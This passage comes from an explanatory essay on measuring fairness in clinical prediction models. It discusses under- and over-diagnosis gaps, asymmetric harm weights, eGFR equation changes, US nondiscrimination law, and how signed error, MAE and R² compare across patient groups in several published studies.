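Only the Boston data included race and insurance. There, the model missed disease more often in women, patients under 20, Black and Hispanic patients, and patients on Medicaid, the public insurance for people with low incomes. Patients in two of these groups often had even higher under-diagnosis rates. Hispanic women, for example, had a higher rate than white women. In the NIH data, by contrast, the rates were highest in men and in patients over 80, although few patients were that old.

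Groups with high under-diagnosis rates tended to have low over-diagnosis rates. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues take this as a sign that the models selectively label under-served patients as healthy, because random noise would raise both rates. However, a difference in how common disease is can produce the same pattern. The calibrated predictions in the blood marker example, where group A is sicker, show it at a threshold of 50:

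| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Ill patients missed (under-diagnosis rate) | 22% | 45% |
| Healthy patients flagged (over-diagnosis rate) | 22% | 7% |
| Unflagged patients who are in fact ill | 22% | 14% |

Group B has twice the under-diagnosis rate of group A, yet an unflagged patient in group B is less likely to be ill than an unflagged patient in group A. The X-ray study found the same reversal among patients the model labeled as having no finding, where women and younger people were less likely to be ill than men and older people. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues attributed this to differences in prevalence.

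Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues argue that under-diagnosis rates should be equal even where prevalence differs. An ill patient whom the model sends to the back of the queue loses care, however rare the disease is in her group. They also consider a missed illness potentially worse than a wrong diagnosis, because a wrongly diagnosed patient still sees a doctor who can correct the error. The argument is strongest for triage, where the model's output determines who is seen first. However, lowering the threshold for one group to find more of its ill patients also flags more of its healthy ones, and they acknowledge that this can create large gaps in over-diagnosis.

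Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, applied the same idea on a larger scale, training 3,456 models on the Boston X-rays across four labels, four patient attributes and six training methods. Under-diagnosis rates differed by up to 30 percentage points between patients aged 18 to 40 and those over 80. Some training methods closed such gaps with little loss in how well the models ranked patients. But among the models for "no finding", those with smaller gaps tended to have larger differences in calibration between groups. The correlation between the two was −0.85 for age and −0.64 for race.

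Equal rates at one hospital also didn't guarantee equal rates at another. In 5 of 16 combinations of label and attribute, the models that were fairer on the Boston data tended to be less fair on X-rays from elsewhere. One model trained at Stanford missed disease about equally often in women and men there, but when Yang and colleagues ran it on the Boston images, it missed disease 3.2 percentage points more often in women. An under-diagnosis rate therefore depends on the patients as well as the model.

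The evidence from eye disease fits an explanation based on prevalence better than one based on historical neglect. In *Evaluate underdiagnosis and overdiagnosis bias of deep learning model*, Lin, Xiao and colleagues (2023) trained a model to detect glaucoma in 37,399 eye photographs of 1,636 people. The model missed glaucoma more often in women, people under 60 and non-Black participants. Glaucoma was less common in each of these groups. It appeared in 4.8% of women's photographs and 8.1% of men's, and in 5.5% of non-Black participants' photographs and 8.7% of Black participants'.

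### Overdiagnosis without an error

Epidemiologists use "overdiagnosis" to mean finding a real disease that would never have caused symptoms or death. Ahn, Kim and Welch reported in 2014 that after ultrasound screening spread in South Korea, thyroid cancer diagnoses rose about fifteenfold between 1993 and 2011, while deaths from the disease hardly changed. Most of the extra patients really had cancer, so in a study of classifiers they would be true positives, not overdiagnoses.

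Lin and colleagues conflate the two meanings of over-diagnosis. They measure it by the false positive rate, but describe the people affected as those "who would never develop" glaucoma. The rate counts people who had no glaucoma when the photograph was taken. Some of them may develop it later, since everyone in the study had raised eye pressure, which is a risk factor. The rate also leaves out people who have glaucoma too mild ever to affect their sight, whom an epidemiologist would call overdiagnosed.

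A regression model can contribute to this kind of overdiagnosis without making any error. Suppose an 85-year-old woman has a measured GFR of 58 and the laboratory estimates it as exactly 58. The result gets flagged and may lead to a diagnosis of chronic kidney disease, even if her kidneys would have worked well enough for the rest of her life. Comparing predictions with true values cannot detect this problem because the prediction is right, so the remedy is to change the threshold or the treatment that follows it. Below, over-diagnosis has the same meaning as in the classifier studies, which is judging a patient to be more ill than they are.

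### Weighting the two directions

For a continuous prediction, each patient has an amount of under-diagnosis and an amount of over-diagnosis, at least one of which is zero. On the severity scale, where a higher score means more ill, they are:

- under-diagnosis = true value − prediction, if this is positive, and otherwise 0
- over-diagnosis = prediction − true value, if this is positive, and otherwise 0

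If U and O are a group's averages of these two amounts, an asymmetric loss gives each direction its own weight:

average harm = w_under × U + w_over × O

Suppose a model's predictions are 5 points too low for everyone in group A and 5 points too high for everyone in group B. The mean absolute error is 5 in both groups because it ignores the direction of the errors.

| Weights (under-diagnosis, over-diagnosis) | Harm in group A | Harm in group B |
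|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 5 | 5 |
| 3 and 1 | 15 | 5 |
| 1 and 3 | 5 | 15 |

A model might underestimate severity in group A and overestimate it by the same amount in group B. If underestimating by one point does three times as much harm as overestimating by one point, group A suffers three times as much harm as group B. If overestimating is more harmful, group B suffers more.

The weights on under- and over-diagnosis have to come from the decision that the prediction supports. Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026), in *KAISEN*, set out the harms for several hospital predictions. When a warning system misses sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, treatment starts late. They cite a finding that, among patients in septic shock, each hour of delay in giving effective antibiotics after blood pressure falls lowers survival by about 7.6% on average. A false alarm leads to blood tests and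 unneeded antibiotics, and staff start to ignore alerts. Under-diagnosis should therefore get the larger weight here.

The balance is less clear when a model predicts whether a patient will die in hospital. An estimate that is too low may leave a deteriorating patient on an ordinary ward. One that is too high may prompt doctors to discuss the end of life with a family too early, or to give more invasive treatment than the patient needs. Roy and colleagues write about predictions of events, but a severity score used for the same decisions could cause the same harms.

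Using this loss to make predictions, as well as to judge them, can create a disparity between groups. With weights of 3 and 1, the prediction that minimises the loss is the value that the patient's true severity has a 75% chance of falling below, rather than the patient's expected severity. If the true severity of patients with the same known facts follows a bell curve with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10, this value is about 57. It rises to about 60 if the standard deviation is 15, so patients in a group about which the model has less information would get higher scores than other patients with the same expected severity.

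A model like this may suit a single alarm, but a doctor who used its score to choose a drug dose would be relying on a number 7 or 10 points too high. When several people use a prediction, it is safer to report an unweighted estimate and apply the weights afterwards, in the audit and in each decision.

### Where on the scale an error falls

The asymmetric loss still treats an error of 5 points the same everywhere on the scale. Diabetes researchers have long had a better method. In 1987 Clarke and colleagues published an error grid for judging blood glucose meters, whose readings patients use to decide whether to take sugar or insulin. The grid plots each reading against the true value and sorts the results into five zones by what the patient would do:

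- **A:** the reading is within 20% of the true value, or both are below 70 milligrams per decilitre, so the patient acts correctly.
- **B:** the error is larger, but acting on it does little or no harm.
- **C:** the patient corrects a glucose level that was acceptable.
- **D:** the patient fails to treat a dangerous level.
- **E:** the patient does the opposite of what is needed, such as taking insulin when glucose is already low.

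An error of 40 can fall into quite different zones:

| True glucose | Reading | Zone | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 90 | D | The patient does not treat dangerously low glucose |
| 90 | 50 | B | The patient takes sugar without needing it |
| 250 | 290 | A | The patient treats high glucose, as she should |

The grid makes harm depend on both the true value and the prediction, instead of only on the difference between them. To compare groups, an auditor can calculate the share of each group's results in each zone, or give each zone a weight and compare the groups' average weights. Two groups with the same average error can then have very different harms if one has more patients with low glucose.

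Clarke's zones have abrupt borders. If the true value is 58, a reading of 69 counts as accurate and a reading of 71 as a dangerous failure. Parkes and colleagues published a grid with smoother borders in 2000, based on the judgements of 100 doctors. The surveillance error grid of 2014 gave each pair of true and measured values a risk score on a continuous scale.

The same approach works for the severity score. Suppose a clinic treats patients who score 50 or above, and a model predicts 5 points too low for everyone. The clinic might assign a harm of 1 to each point of under-diagnosis, because doctors also use the score to decide how closely to follow a patient, and a further 50 to each patient who loses treatment. In a group with a mean severity of 50 and a standard deviation of 15, 13.1% of patients lose treatment, and the average harm is 5 + 0.131 × 50, or 11.5. In a group with a mean of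 40 and the same standard deviation, 9.4% lose treatment, and the average harm is 9.7. The same error causes more harm in the first group because more of its patients are near the threshold.

### Kidney function: four uses of one estimate

A low eGFR means poor kidney function, so an estimate that is too high causes under-diagnosis. What follows depends on how doctors use it:

| Use | Estimate too high | Estimate too low |
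|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | Disease goes untreated | A healthy person gets tests, worry and perhaps a diagnosis |
| Drug dosing | The dose is too large and the drug builds up | The dose is too small, or the doctor withholds a useful drug |
| Transplant waiting list | The patient starts collecting waiting time late | The patient starts early, ahead of others who are equally ill |
| Living donation | Surgeons may take a kidney from someone who needs both | The hospital turns away a suitable donor |

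These uses also involve different parts of the scale. The threshold for flagging a diagnosis is an eGFR of 60, but the American label for metformin, a common diabetes drug, rules it out only below 30. Patients can start building up waiting time on the US transplant list at 20 or below. International guidance on living donors treats 90 or above as acceptable and leaves values from 60 to 89 to individual judgement. An estimate 5 points too high can delay a transplant for a patient whose true value is 18, but has no effect on a healthy 30-year-old whose true value is 115.

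The use of race in the kidney equation shows how these harms fall on groups. The 2009 CKD-EPI equation multiplied the estimate by 1.159 for Black patients. A 60-year-old man with a creatinine of 1.4 had an eGFR of 63 if he was Black and 54 if he was not, so he was flagged only if he was not Black. The race-free 2021 equation gives 58 in both cases, so he is flagged regardless of race.

Inker and colleagues, who developed the new equation, compared the equations with measured GFR in people whose data they had not used to build it. The median errors, as estimate minus measurement, were:

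| Equation | Black participants | Other participants |
|---|---|---|
| 2009, with race | +3.7 | +0.5 |
| 2009, leaving out the multiplier | −7.1 | +0.5 |
| 2021, without race | −3.6 | +3.9 |

For Black participants, the new equation replaced an overestimate with an underestimate of almost the same size. For everyone else, it turned a negligible error into an overestimate of about 4. Someone who compared only the size of the errors would conclude that the equation did not help Black patients and left other patients worse off.

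The asymmetric loss can give a different answer. As a rough calculation, suppose that every patient has the median error for their group. The harms before and after the change are then:

| Weights (estimate too high, too low) | Black patients | Other patients |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 3.7, then 3.6 | 0.5, then 3.9 |
| 3 and 1 | 11.1, then 3.6 | 1.5, then 11.7 |
| 1 and 3 | 3.7, then 10.8 | 0.5, then 3.9 |

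If missed disease is the main harm, Black patients gain a lot from the new equation and other patients lose about as much. If the main harm is unnecessary limits on, for example, drugs or donation, Black patients are worse off too. We cannot tell from the error measurements which description is right.

The calculation also assumes that a missed case does the same harm in both groups. Black Americans develop kidney failure far more often than white Americans, so an overestimate that delays treatment probably harms them more. That is a reason to give their under-diagnosis a larger weight, although the comparison would then depend on another estimate.

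Diao and colleagues (2023) used a national health survey to project what the switch from the 2009 equation would do across the United States:

| Projected change | Black adults | Other adults |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis of chronic kidney disease | 434,000 gain one | 5.51 million lose one |
| Stage of the disease | 584,000 move to a more advanced stage | 4.59 million move to a less advanced stage |
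| Eligibility to donate a kidney | 246,000 lose it | 3.96 million gain it |
| Referral to a kidney specialist | 41,800 gain one | 75,800 lose one |
| Drug doses | 222,000 have a dose reduced | 1.47 million avoid a reduction |

These counts of changed decisions do not show which decisions were right. The survey did not measure GFR directly, so its data cannot distinguish Black adults whose disease the old equation missed from healthy Black adults whose GFR the new equation underestimates. Given the errors Inker and colleagues found, the 434,000 new diagnoses probably include both groups.

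The clearest case of past harm is the transplant list. Under the 2009 equation, a 60-year-old Black man reached an eGFR of 20 at a creatinine of about 3.6, while other men his age reached it at 3.2. Under the new equation, both reach it at 3.4. From January 2023, the national transplant network required hospitals to find Black candidates whose waiting time had started late because of the old formula. The Associated Press reported that by March 2024, more than 14,300 of them had received credit for an average of two more years of waiting time. Because candidates compete for the same kidneys, each correction also moved someone else back.

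Adding a second blood marker helps more than any choice of weights. Inker and colleagues found that a race-free equation using both creatinine and cystatin C was more accurate than the one using creatinine alone, and its errors differed less between Black and other participants.

### Who sets the weights?

Error grids are based on clinicians' judgments of how harmful an error is. Surveying clinicians is practical, and they see what happens to many patients after a wrong reading. They are less well placed to judge harms outside the clinic, such as an applicant losing a job because of a lung test.

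*What makes clinical machine learning fair?* leaves most of the choices to a model's developers, who should pick a fairness measure that suits the clinical task, decide which differences between groups to correct, and consult clinical experts about differences that may have a biological cause. For a serious condition that needs immediate treatment, the paper considers extra false alarms more acceptable than extra missed cases. To decide whether a gap is acceptable, developers should consider its size, how many patients it affects and how much risk it creates for them. The paper sets no numerical limit.

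Clinical guidelines already imply weights for these harms but rarely state them. Flagging an eGFR below 60 instead of below 50 means accepting more unnecessary follow-up to miss fewer cases. The KDIGO advice to repeat a low test limits the harm of an underestimate, but only for patients who get the second test. If one group gets it less often, the same underestimate harms that group more, and using a single pair of weights for everyone would hide this difference.

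Patients may weigh the two errors differently from doctors and from each other. Before back surgery, one patient may worry most about an operation that doesn't help, and another about a further year of pain. Each patient can apply her own weights to the predicted disability score. An auditor could report U and O separately for each group instead of combining them.

If one combined figure is necessary, the auditor can at least show how much the comparison between groups depends on the weights given to under- and over-diagnosis. Suppose predictions are 5 points too low in group A and 12 points too high in group B. Group A has the greater harm only if a point of under-diagnosis is more than 2.4 times as bad as a point of over-diagnosis. People who disagree about whether the right ratio is 3 or 10 can still agree that group A is worse off, but if they disagree about whether it is 2 or 3, the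 auditor cannot determine which group is worse off.

Developers who agree on how to weight harms may still choose different models. "What makes clinical machine learning fair?" describes two possible goals. An egalitarian developer minimizes the difference between the best-off and worst-off groups, while a "maximin" developer does the best for the worst-off group. Suppose the present model causes a harm of 15 in group A and 5 in group B. One replacement would cause 12 in both groups, and another would cause 10 in group A and 2 in group B. An egalitarian developer would choose the first because it removes the gap, although both groups would be better off with the second, which a maximin developer would choose. For harms to health, the maximin goal is easier to defend here, since nobody benefits from the extra harm needed to remove the gap. The paper recommends the maximin goal when the worst-off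 group is large or more at risk of serious complications.

### Two-sided harm under US health law

American law gives hospitals a reason to care about errors in both directions. Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act bans discrimination by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability in health programmes that receive federal money. A 2024 rule applies the ban to "patient care decision support tools", which include both AI models and simpler formulas. Hospitals and other providers had to comply with the rule's section on these tools, § 92.210, by May 2025.

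La Cava, Cohen and Aysola, in *The future of algorithmic nondiscrimination compliance in the affordable care act*, argue that a clinical prediction tool can benefit patients both by identifying those who need care and by sparing others an intervention they don't need. An error in either direction may therefore deny a patient a benefit, which the law forbids. On this reading, a hospital cannot defend a model just by showing that it misses ill patients at an equally low rate in every group.

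The harms of under- and over-diagnosis are difficult to define because equal error rates conflict with calibration. La Cava and colleagues simulate two groups in which 20% and 50% of patients have the outcome. If a model detects 80% of ill patients and wrongly flags 10% of healthy ones in both groups, 67% of flagged patients in the first group are ill, compared with 89% in the second. If the hospital sets separate thresholds to make flags equally reliable, the model misses more ill patients in the first group and flags more healthy ones in the second. Someone could call any of these differences unfair. La Cava and colleagues ask regulators to state which kinds of error count as discrimination, and recommend that developers prioritize the error that does more harm in each use.

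The rule requires regular checks only for tools that use a protected attribute as an input. The race-free kidney equation appears to be covered because it still uses age and sex. A chest X-ray model that uses only the image would not be, although such models produced the under-diagnosis gaps described above. La Cava and colleagues warn that developers may drop protected attributes just to avoid the checks, even when this makes a model less accurate or less fair. They also doubt the government's estimate that an organisation can review all its tools in one hour, because experts took ten months to review the kidney equation.

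Section 92.210 was still in force in mid-2026. A federal court struck down parts of the 2024 rule in October 2025, but a notice in the Federal Register (2026) lists only provisions on gender identity, not § 92.210. HHS, the US health department, said in June 2026 that it would continue to enforce the rule's protections on race, colour, national origin, age and disability, as well as the protections on sex that the court had left in place.

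Enforcement on race has become less certain since then. In July 2026 HHS removed "disparate impact" from its regulations under Title VI, an older civil rights law on race, colour and national origin. A practice has a disparate impact if it harms one group more than others, whether or not anyone intended it. HHS will still consider statistical differences, but only as part of the evidence of intentional discrimination. LeadingAge's *HHS Eliminates Disparate Impact Provisions from Title VI Regulations* (2026) notes that the change applies only to Title VI, and that the Supreme Court ruled in 2001 that individuals cannot sue over disparate impact under that law.

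The July change could still matter for clinical models, because Section 1557 relies on older civil rights laws for enforcement. La Cava and colleagues expected most cases about decision tools to concern disparate impact, since developers rarely set out to make a model less accurate for one group. An eGFR equation whose estimates are 4 points too low for Black patients would be a typical example. It is now unclear whether regulators or courts would act on such a gap under Section 1557 without evidence of intent. Title VI does not cover gaps by age, sex or disability, so the change does not affect them directly.

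## Which measures of prediction error can be compared between groups?

A clinic that has its patients' true values can subtract them from the predictions and compare the errors between groups without naming a favourable outcome, choosing a threshold or agreeing on harm weights. But it still has to summarise each group's errors in a single number, and the usual ways of doing this can give opposite impressions of the same model.

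### The average signed error

The signed error is the prediction minus the true value. The mean signed error gap compares its average between groups:

mean signed error gap = average signed error in group B − average signed error in group A

If a model's severity scores are right on average for group A and 5 points too low on average for group B, the gap in average error is −5 points. The sign shows the direction of the gap, and the size is in points on the clinical scale, so a doctor can judge it. A perfect predictor always has a gap of zero.

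The idea comes from educational testing, where Anne Cleary proposed in 1968 that a test is biased for a group if the formula that predicts later performance from it makes "consistent nonzero errors of prediction" for the group's members. She applied the rule to the college grades of Black and white students at three American colleges. At two of them, the groups' regression lines did not differ significantly. At the third, a single line for both groups predicted higher grades for Black students than they earned. Because Cleary compared whole regression lines, her rule covers errors at every test score, not only the average error.

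Errors in opposite directions cancel in an average. Suppose half of group B is severely ill and half is mildly ill, and the model's predictions are 10 points too low for the severe half and 10 points too high for the mild half. The average signed error is zero, although every prediction is wrong by 10 points.

Good models also produce this pattern. In the blood marker example, the best prediction is pulled towards the group's mean. For group A, it averages 65 among patients with a true severity of 75, and 35 among those with a true severity of 25. Errors of −10 and +10 at the two ends therefore do not prove that the model is flawed.

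The average error can also differ between groups when the model gives equally ill patients the same predictions. Suppose its errors in both groups are −10 in severe cases and +10 in mild ones, but half of group A is severely ill and only 30% of group B is. The average error is then 0 in group A and +4 in group B. This 4-point gap comes entirely from the mix of severe and mild cases. Comparing errors within bands of severity would show this, if each band has enough patients.

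Medical researchers seldom use the signed error to compare groups. *Unmasking bias in artificial intelligence* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 20 studies of bias in models built from health records. Three used the mean absolute or squared error, which don't show whether predictions are too high or too low, and only two used a measure of the average signed error.

### Absolute errors, and each direction on its own

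Besides ignoring the direction of errors, the mean absolute error has a less obvious flaw when a few patients are much more ill than the rest. Suppose four fifths of a group have a severity of 10 and one fifth have a severity of 60, and the model cannot tell them apart. It could predict 10 for everyone or the group's average, 20:

| | Predict 10 for everyone | Predict 20 for everyone |
|---|---|---|
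| Mean signed error | −10 | 0 |
| Mean absolute error | 10 | 16 |
| Root-mean-square error | 22 | 20 |

The mean absolute error is lower for the first model, which predicts mild illness for every severely ill patient. The root-mean-square error is lower for the second model, because squaring the errors before averaging them gives large errors more weight. An auditor who compares only absolute errors can therefore conclude that a model works well for a group even when it predicts mild illness for the group's severe cases.

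A better approach is to report the two directions separately, using the averages U and O from the asymmetric loss. On the severity scale, where U measures underestimation and O overestimation, they contain both of the other measures:

- mean signed error = O − U
- mean absolute error = O + U

In the example with errors of −10 and +10, U and O are both 5. If group A has no errors, the underestimation and overestimation gaps are 5 points each, while the mean signed error gap is zero.

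In 2017, Yao and Huang proposed measuring gaps in underestimation and overestimation separately for recommender systems, such as those that suggest courses to students. Their method averages each group's errors for each course before separating underestimates from overestimates, so opposite errors about the same course still cancel. A clinical version could average within bands of severity instead. If it averaged over the whole group first, the errors of −10 and +10 would cancel again.

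Patient-level gaps have the opposite weakness, because they also depend on how widely errors are scattered. If errors follow a bell curve around zero, U and O are each about 0.4 times the standard deviation of the errors. With standard deviations of 10 in group A and 15 in group B, U and O are both about 4 in group A and 6 in group B, so the underestimation and overestimation gaps are each about 2 points. These gaps arise because the model's predictions are less precise for group B, not because they are too low on average.

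### Why R-squared is a poor comparison

R-squared is the share of the variation in a group's outcomes that the model explains:

R² = 1 − sum of squared errors / sum of squared distances from the group's average outcome

The denominator depends on how much patients differ from each other, which has nothing to do with the quality of the predictions. Suppose that the errors average zero and have the same spread in both groups, but true severity varies more in group A:

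| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of true severity | 20 | 10 |
| Standard deviation of errors | 7 | 7 |
| Mean absolute error | 5.6 | 5.6 |
| R² | 1 − 49/400 = 0.88 | 1 − 49/100 = 0.51 |

Someone comparing R² would conclude that the model predicts poorly for group B, even though errors are the same size in both groups. Conversely, if the standard deviation of errors in group A doubled to 14, R² would be 0.51 in both groups, even though errors would be twice as large in group A as in group B.

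R² is useful when the aim is to tell patients in the same group apart, because an error of 7 points changes their order more when they all have similar severity. R² is the wrong measure of how far a patient's prediction is likely to be from the true value.

A study of people with ataxia, a loss of balance and coordination, shows the problem in real data. In *Leveraging machine learning for digital gait analysis in ataxia*, Wegner, Grobe-Einsler and colleagues (2026) used video to predict a neurologist's rating of a patient's gait. The scale runs from 0 (normal) to 8 (unable to walk), and the patients had ratings of 0 to 4. The best model had an R² of 0.589 and a root-mean-square error of 0.686. When they repeated the experiment with healthy people included, R² rose to 0.638, but the error also rose, to 0.705. The healthy volunteers increased the spread of ratings, so the model explained a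 larger share of the variation even though its errors were larger.

Wegner and colleagues avoided R² when they compared sexes and age groups, citing its sensitivity to sample size. Any estimate from a small group has that problem. A stronger reason to avoid R² is that it depends on how much outcomes vary within each group.

In the back surgery models, too, R² and mean absolute error gave opposite rankings for the two types of operation. R² was better for operations on a narrowed canal than for disc operations (0.31 against 0.27), but the mean absolute error was worse (12.05 against 11.32 points).

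### The share of predictions close enough

Many clinicians would rather know how often a prediction is close enough to use than how large the average error is. Kidney researchers report P30, the share of GFR estimates within 30% of the measured value. An auditor can compare such shares between groups instead of average errors.

The share of predictions within a tolerance depends on the tolerance chosen, and it doesn't reflect how far inside or outside the tolerance each error falls. If a model's severity scores are exact in group A and 9 points too low for everyone in group B, a tolerance of 10 points gives a share of 100% in both groups, while a tolerance of 8 points gives 100% in group A and 0% in group B.

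P30 uses a tolerance of 30%, which is 6 millilitres per minute when the true GFR is 20 but 30 millilitres per minute when it is 100. A group with worse kidney function therefore has to meet a stricter limit in absolute terms. That may be reasonable for drug doses, which often depend on proportions, but it makes P30 a poor guide to whether two groups have errors of equal size.

### Were the back surgery models fair?

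Joakimsen and colleagues concluded that their back surgery models were fair. Errors hardly differed between men and women, and their range was only slightly wider among older and less educated patients. The largest differences were by native language:

| Mean error in predicted disability (points) | Non-native speakers | Native speakers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrowed spinal canal | −4.3 | 0.3 | 4.6 |
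| Herniated disc | −1.9 | 1.3 | 3.2 |

The direction of these errors is unclear because the article does not define their sign. According to the article, the models "consistently underestimated improvement" among non-native speakers. Improvement is a fall in the disability score, so underestimating it means predicting too much disability. The prediction minus the true score would then be positive, but the reported errors are negative. Either Joakimsen and colleagues subtracted the prediction from the true score, or the description is reversed and the models overestimated improvement.

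The difference matters to patients because a non-native speaker may turn down an operation that would have helped if the forecasts are too pessimistic, or accept one that disappoints her if they are too optimistic.

Earlier evidence from the same registry suggests that the forecasts are too optimistic for non-native speakers. *A prognostic model for failure and worsening after lumbar microdiscectomy* (Werner, Grotle and colleagues, 2021) studied disc operations and adjusted for factors such as education, smoking, anxiety and duration of pain. The odds of failure were 1.7 times as high for non-native speakers as for native speakers among patients with medium disability before surgery, and 2.4 times as high among those with high disability. Native language is not among the 22 inputs of the newer models, so they give much the same forecast to native and non-native speakers who are otherwise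 alike. If the non-native speakers then do worse, their predicted disability scores were too low.

This evidence is indirect because Werner and colleagues studied disc operations, including emergencies, while the larger gap is for narrowed canals. Publishing each group's average predicted and actual scores would settle the question. The calculations below assume that each error is the predicted score minus the actual score.

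Joakimsen and colleagues argue that the differences would be small in practice because they are below the questionnaire's standard error of measurement, which is about 6 points. This is how much one patient's score typically varies when her back has not changed. It is a sensible standard for deciding whether a single patient has improved, but it does not apply to group averages, because random variation mostly cancels out over many patients. The average of 100 patients' scores has a measurement error of 6/√100, or 0.6 points.

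Group averages can be estimated precisely, as another Norwegian study shows. In *Symptom burden and follow-up of patients with neck and back complaints* (Bjørneboe, Bratsberg and colleagues, 2024), 8,431 Norwegian and 1,328 non-Norwegian patients at outpatient clinics completed the same disability questionnaire. The non-Norwegian patients scored 6.2 points higher on average (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 7.2). The 4.6-point gap in the surgery model is about three quarters as large as this difference in disability.

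The article gives neither confidence intervals for the language gaps nor the number of non-native speakers in the test data, but we can make a rough estimate. For large groups, the interval is:

gap ± 1.96 × √(s_A²/n_A + s_B²/n_B)

Here s is the standard deviation of a group's errors and n is the number of patients in the group. If errors follow a bell curve, a mean absolute error of 12 points implies a standard deviation of about 15. The test data for narrowed canals should contain about 4,300 patients. If 5.6% of them are non-native speakers, as in the study by Werner and colleagues, the group has about 240 patients, and the interval for the gap runs from 2.6 to 6.6 points. Even with only 50 non-native speakers, the interval would just exclude zero.

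A real gap can be unimportant, but correcting an error of 4.3 points would change some patients' decisions. Although a typical forecast misses by 12 points, the 4.3-point error shifts the forecasts of the whole group in the same direction. Suppose a non-native speaker can expect her disability to fall by exactly 14 points, the minimum for success after an operation for a narrowed canal. Her chance of success is then about 50%, but a forecast that is 4.3 points too optimistic implies a chance of 61%.

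Other error measures would have largely hidden the gap. With bell-shaped errors and a standard deviation of 15 in both groups, they would look like this for narrowed canals:

| Measure | Non-native speakers | Native speakers |
|---|---|---|
| Mean signed error | −4.3 | 0.3 |
| Average underestimation (U) | 8.4 | 5.8 |
| Average overestimation (O) | 4.1 | 6.1 |
| Mean absolute error | 12.5 | 12.0 |
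| Share of predictions within 10 points | 48% | 50% |

The mean absolute errors differ by only half a point, because individual errors are so large that a shift of 4 or 5 points hardly changes their average size. The gap is visible only in the signed error and when overestimates and underestimates are measured separately.

The registry also leaves out patients who could not give consent because of a language barrier. The non-native speakers in the data therefore probably speak better Norwegian than some of the patients surgeons will see, and nobody knows how accurate the forecasts are for the excluded patients. The reported evidence does not support calling the models fair with respect to language.

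### Bone age without a true bone age

Every measure so far needs a true value to compare with the prediction, and researchers sometimes use a substitute. Somasundaram and colleagues compared the estimates of three bone age models with children's actual ages. On average, all three models put the skeleton ahead of the child's age, and by more in some groups than in others. The differences between groups, in months, were as follows, with 95% intervals calculated from the reported ones:

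| Model | Black minus White children | Hispanic minus non-Hispanic children | Boys minus girls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cincinnati Children's | 2.9 (2.1 to 3.7) | 5.2 (3.2 to 7.2) | 4.5 (3.9 to 5.1) |
| Stanford | 3.1 (2.3 to 3.9) | 4.9 (2.9 to 7.0) | 3.1 (2.4 to 3.7) |
| MedImageInsight | 2.2 (1.4 to 3.0) | 5.7 (3.7 to 7.7) | −0.3 (−1.0 to 0.3) |

These gaps do not measure prediction error, because a model can correctly detect that a healthy child's skeleton is more or less mature than is usual for the child's age. All three models also follow an old standard of maturity, the Greulich and Pyle atlas of 1959. Its reference X-rays came mostly from White, upper-middle-class children in Ohio between 1931 and 1942, and children now mature earlier.

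On 200 X-rays that experts had read using the atlas, the Stanford model's average error was 0.04 months. In the larger study, its estimates were 7 months ahead of the children's actual ages, so most of that difference probably comes from the atlas rather than the model. Comparing the model's estimates with the expert readings could show whether its errors differ by race, but the reported results for those 200 X-rays are not broken down by group.

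The models all assessed the same children, so the true difference in maturity between boys and girls is the same for every model, and any disagreement about it must come from prediction error. The Cincinnati model puts boys 4.5 months further ahead than girls, while MedImageInsight puts boys 0.3 months less far ahead than girls. These estimates differ by 4.8 months, so at least one of the models has an error gap between the sexes of 2.4 months or more.

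The racial and ethnic differences are similar in all three models. Black and Hispanic children's skeletons may really have been more mature, or the models may share an error, since they were all trained on the same collection of X-rays.

The difference between the groups also changes with age, which the averages don't show. In the Cincinnati model, the lead of bone age over actual age shrinks by about 0.08 months per month of age in Black children and by 0.05 in White children. The difference between the two groups therefore falls by about 4 months over ten years, more than its average of 2.9 months. Part of the trend may be artificial, since no estimate exceeds 18 years.

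Even a difference of a few months affects how many children end up far from the average. Suppose a clinic investigates every child whose bone age is more than two years ahead of their actual age. If the gaps between bone age and actual age followed bell curves with the Stanford model's averages and spreads, the clinic would investigate about 10% of White, 16% of Black and 21% of Hispanic children. The X-rays came from children with suspected injuries and looked normal, so most of those children are presumably healthy. Extra investigations would burden them whether the gaps came from the model, the atlas or a real difference in maturity.

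### What a small group can show

Even the smallest group in the bone age study had 216 children, whereas only 16 people, 3 of them men, supplied enough data for *Personalised depression forecasting using mobile sensor data and ecological momentary assessment* (Kathan, Harrer and colleagues, 2022). That study had recruited 65 people. It used phone data and participants' own reports to predict daily scores on the PHQ-2, a two-question depression scale from 0 to 6.

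They compared men and women using both the mean absolute error and the mean signed error. Besides an ordinary model, they tried three ways of adapting the model to the individual or the sex. For forecasts of the next day's score, the gaps were:

| Model | Absolute error, women minus men | Signed error, women minus men |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | −0.369 | +0.630 |
| Final layers adjusted for each person | −0.279 | +0.051 |
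| Separate models for women and men | −0.449 | −0.081 |
| Inputs standardised for each person | −0.330 | +0.275 |

The first column means that errors were larger for men under every model. The second means that, relative to their actual scores, the ordinary model's forecasts were higher for women than for men. (The article's text describes this result as a negative bias, but its formula and its table both make it positive.)

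The separate models nearly eliminated the difference between the sexes in signed error but increased it in absolute error. The gaps also don't show which group's forecasts are wrong. A gap of +0.630 could mean that forecasts were too high for women, too low for men or some of each, so it's better to report each group's average error as well as the gap.

With only three men, even these conclusions are speculative. Each man supplied at least ten daily scores, but repeated scores from one person are not independent evidence about men in general. If the men's average errors vary with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, a sample of three gives men's average error only to within 1.2 points, about twice the largest gap in the table. The study therefore has too little evidence for its claim that personalised models are fairer between the sexes.

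In the ataxia study, the root-mean-square error was 0.751 for the 60 women and 0.634 for the 59 men, or 18% higher for women. Wegner and colleagues judged that there was no relevant difference, but gave no confidence interval. If we count each participant once and assume normally distributed errors, the interval runs from 8% lower for women to about 50% higher, so the data are compatible with both no difference and a large one. Root-mean-square error also doesn't measure the direction of errors, so it can't show whether the model rates women's walking as too impaired or not impaired enough.

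A gap that is not statistically significant is weak evidence of fairness when one group is small. To show that a model is fair, an auditor needs to choose the largest acceptable gap in advance and check that the gap's whole confidence interval lies within that limit.

### Limits for pulse oximeters

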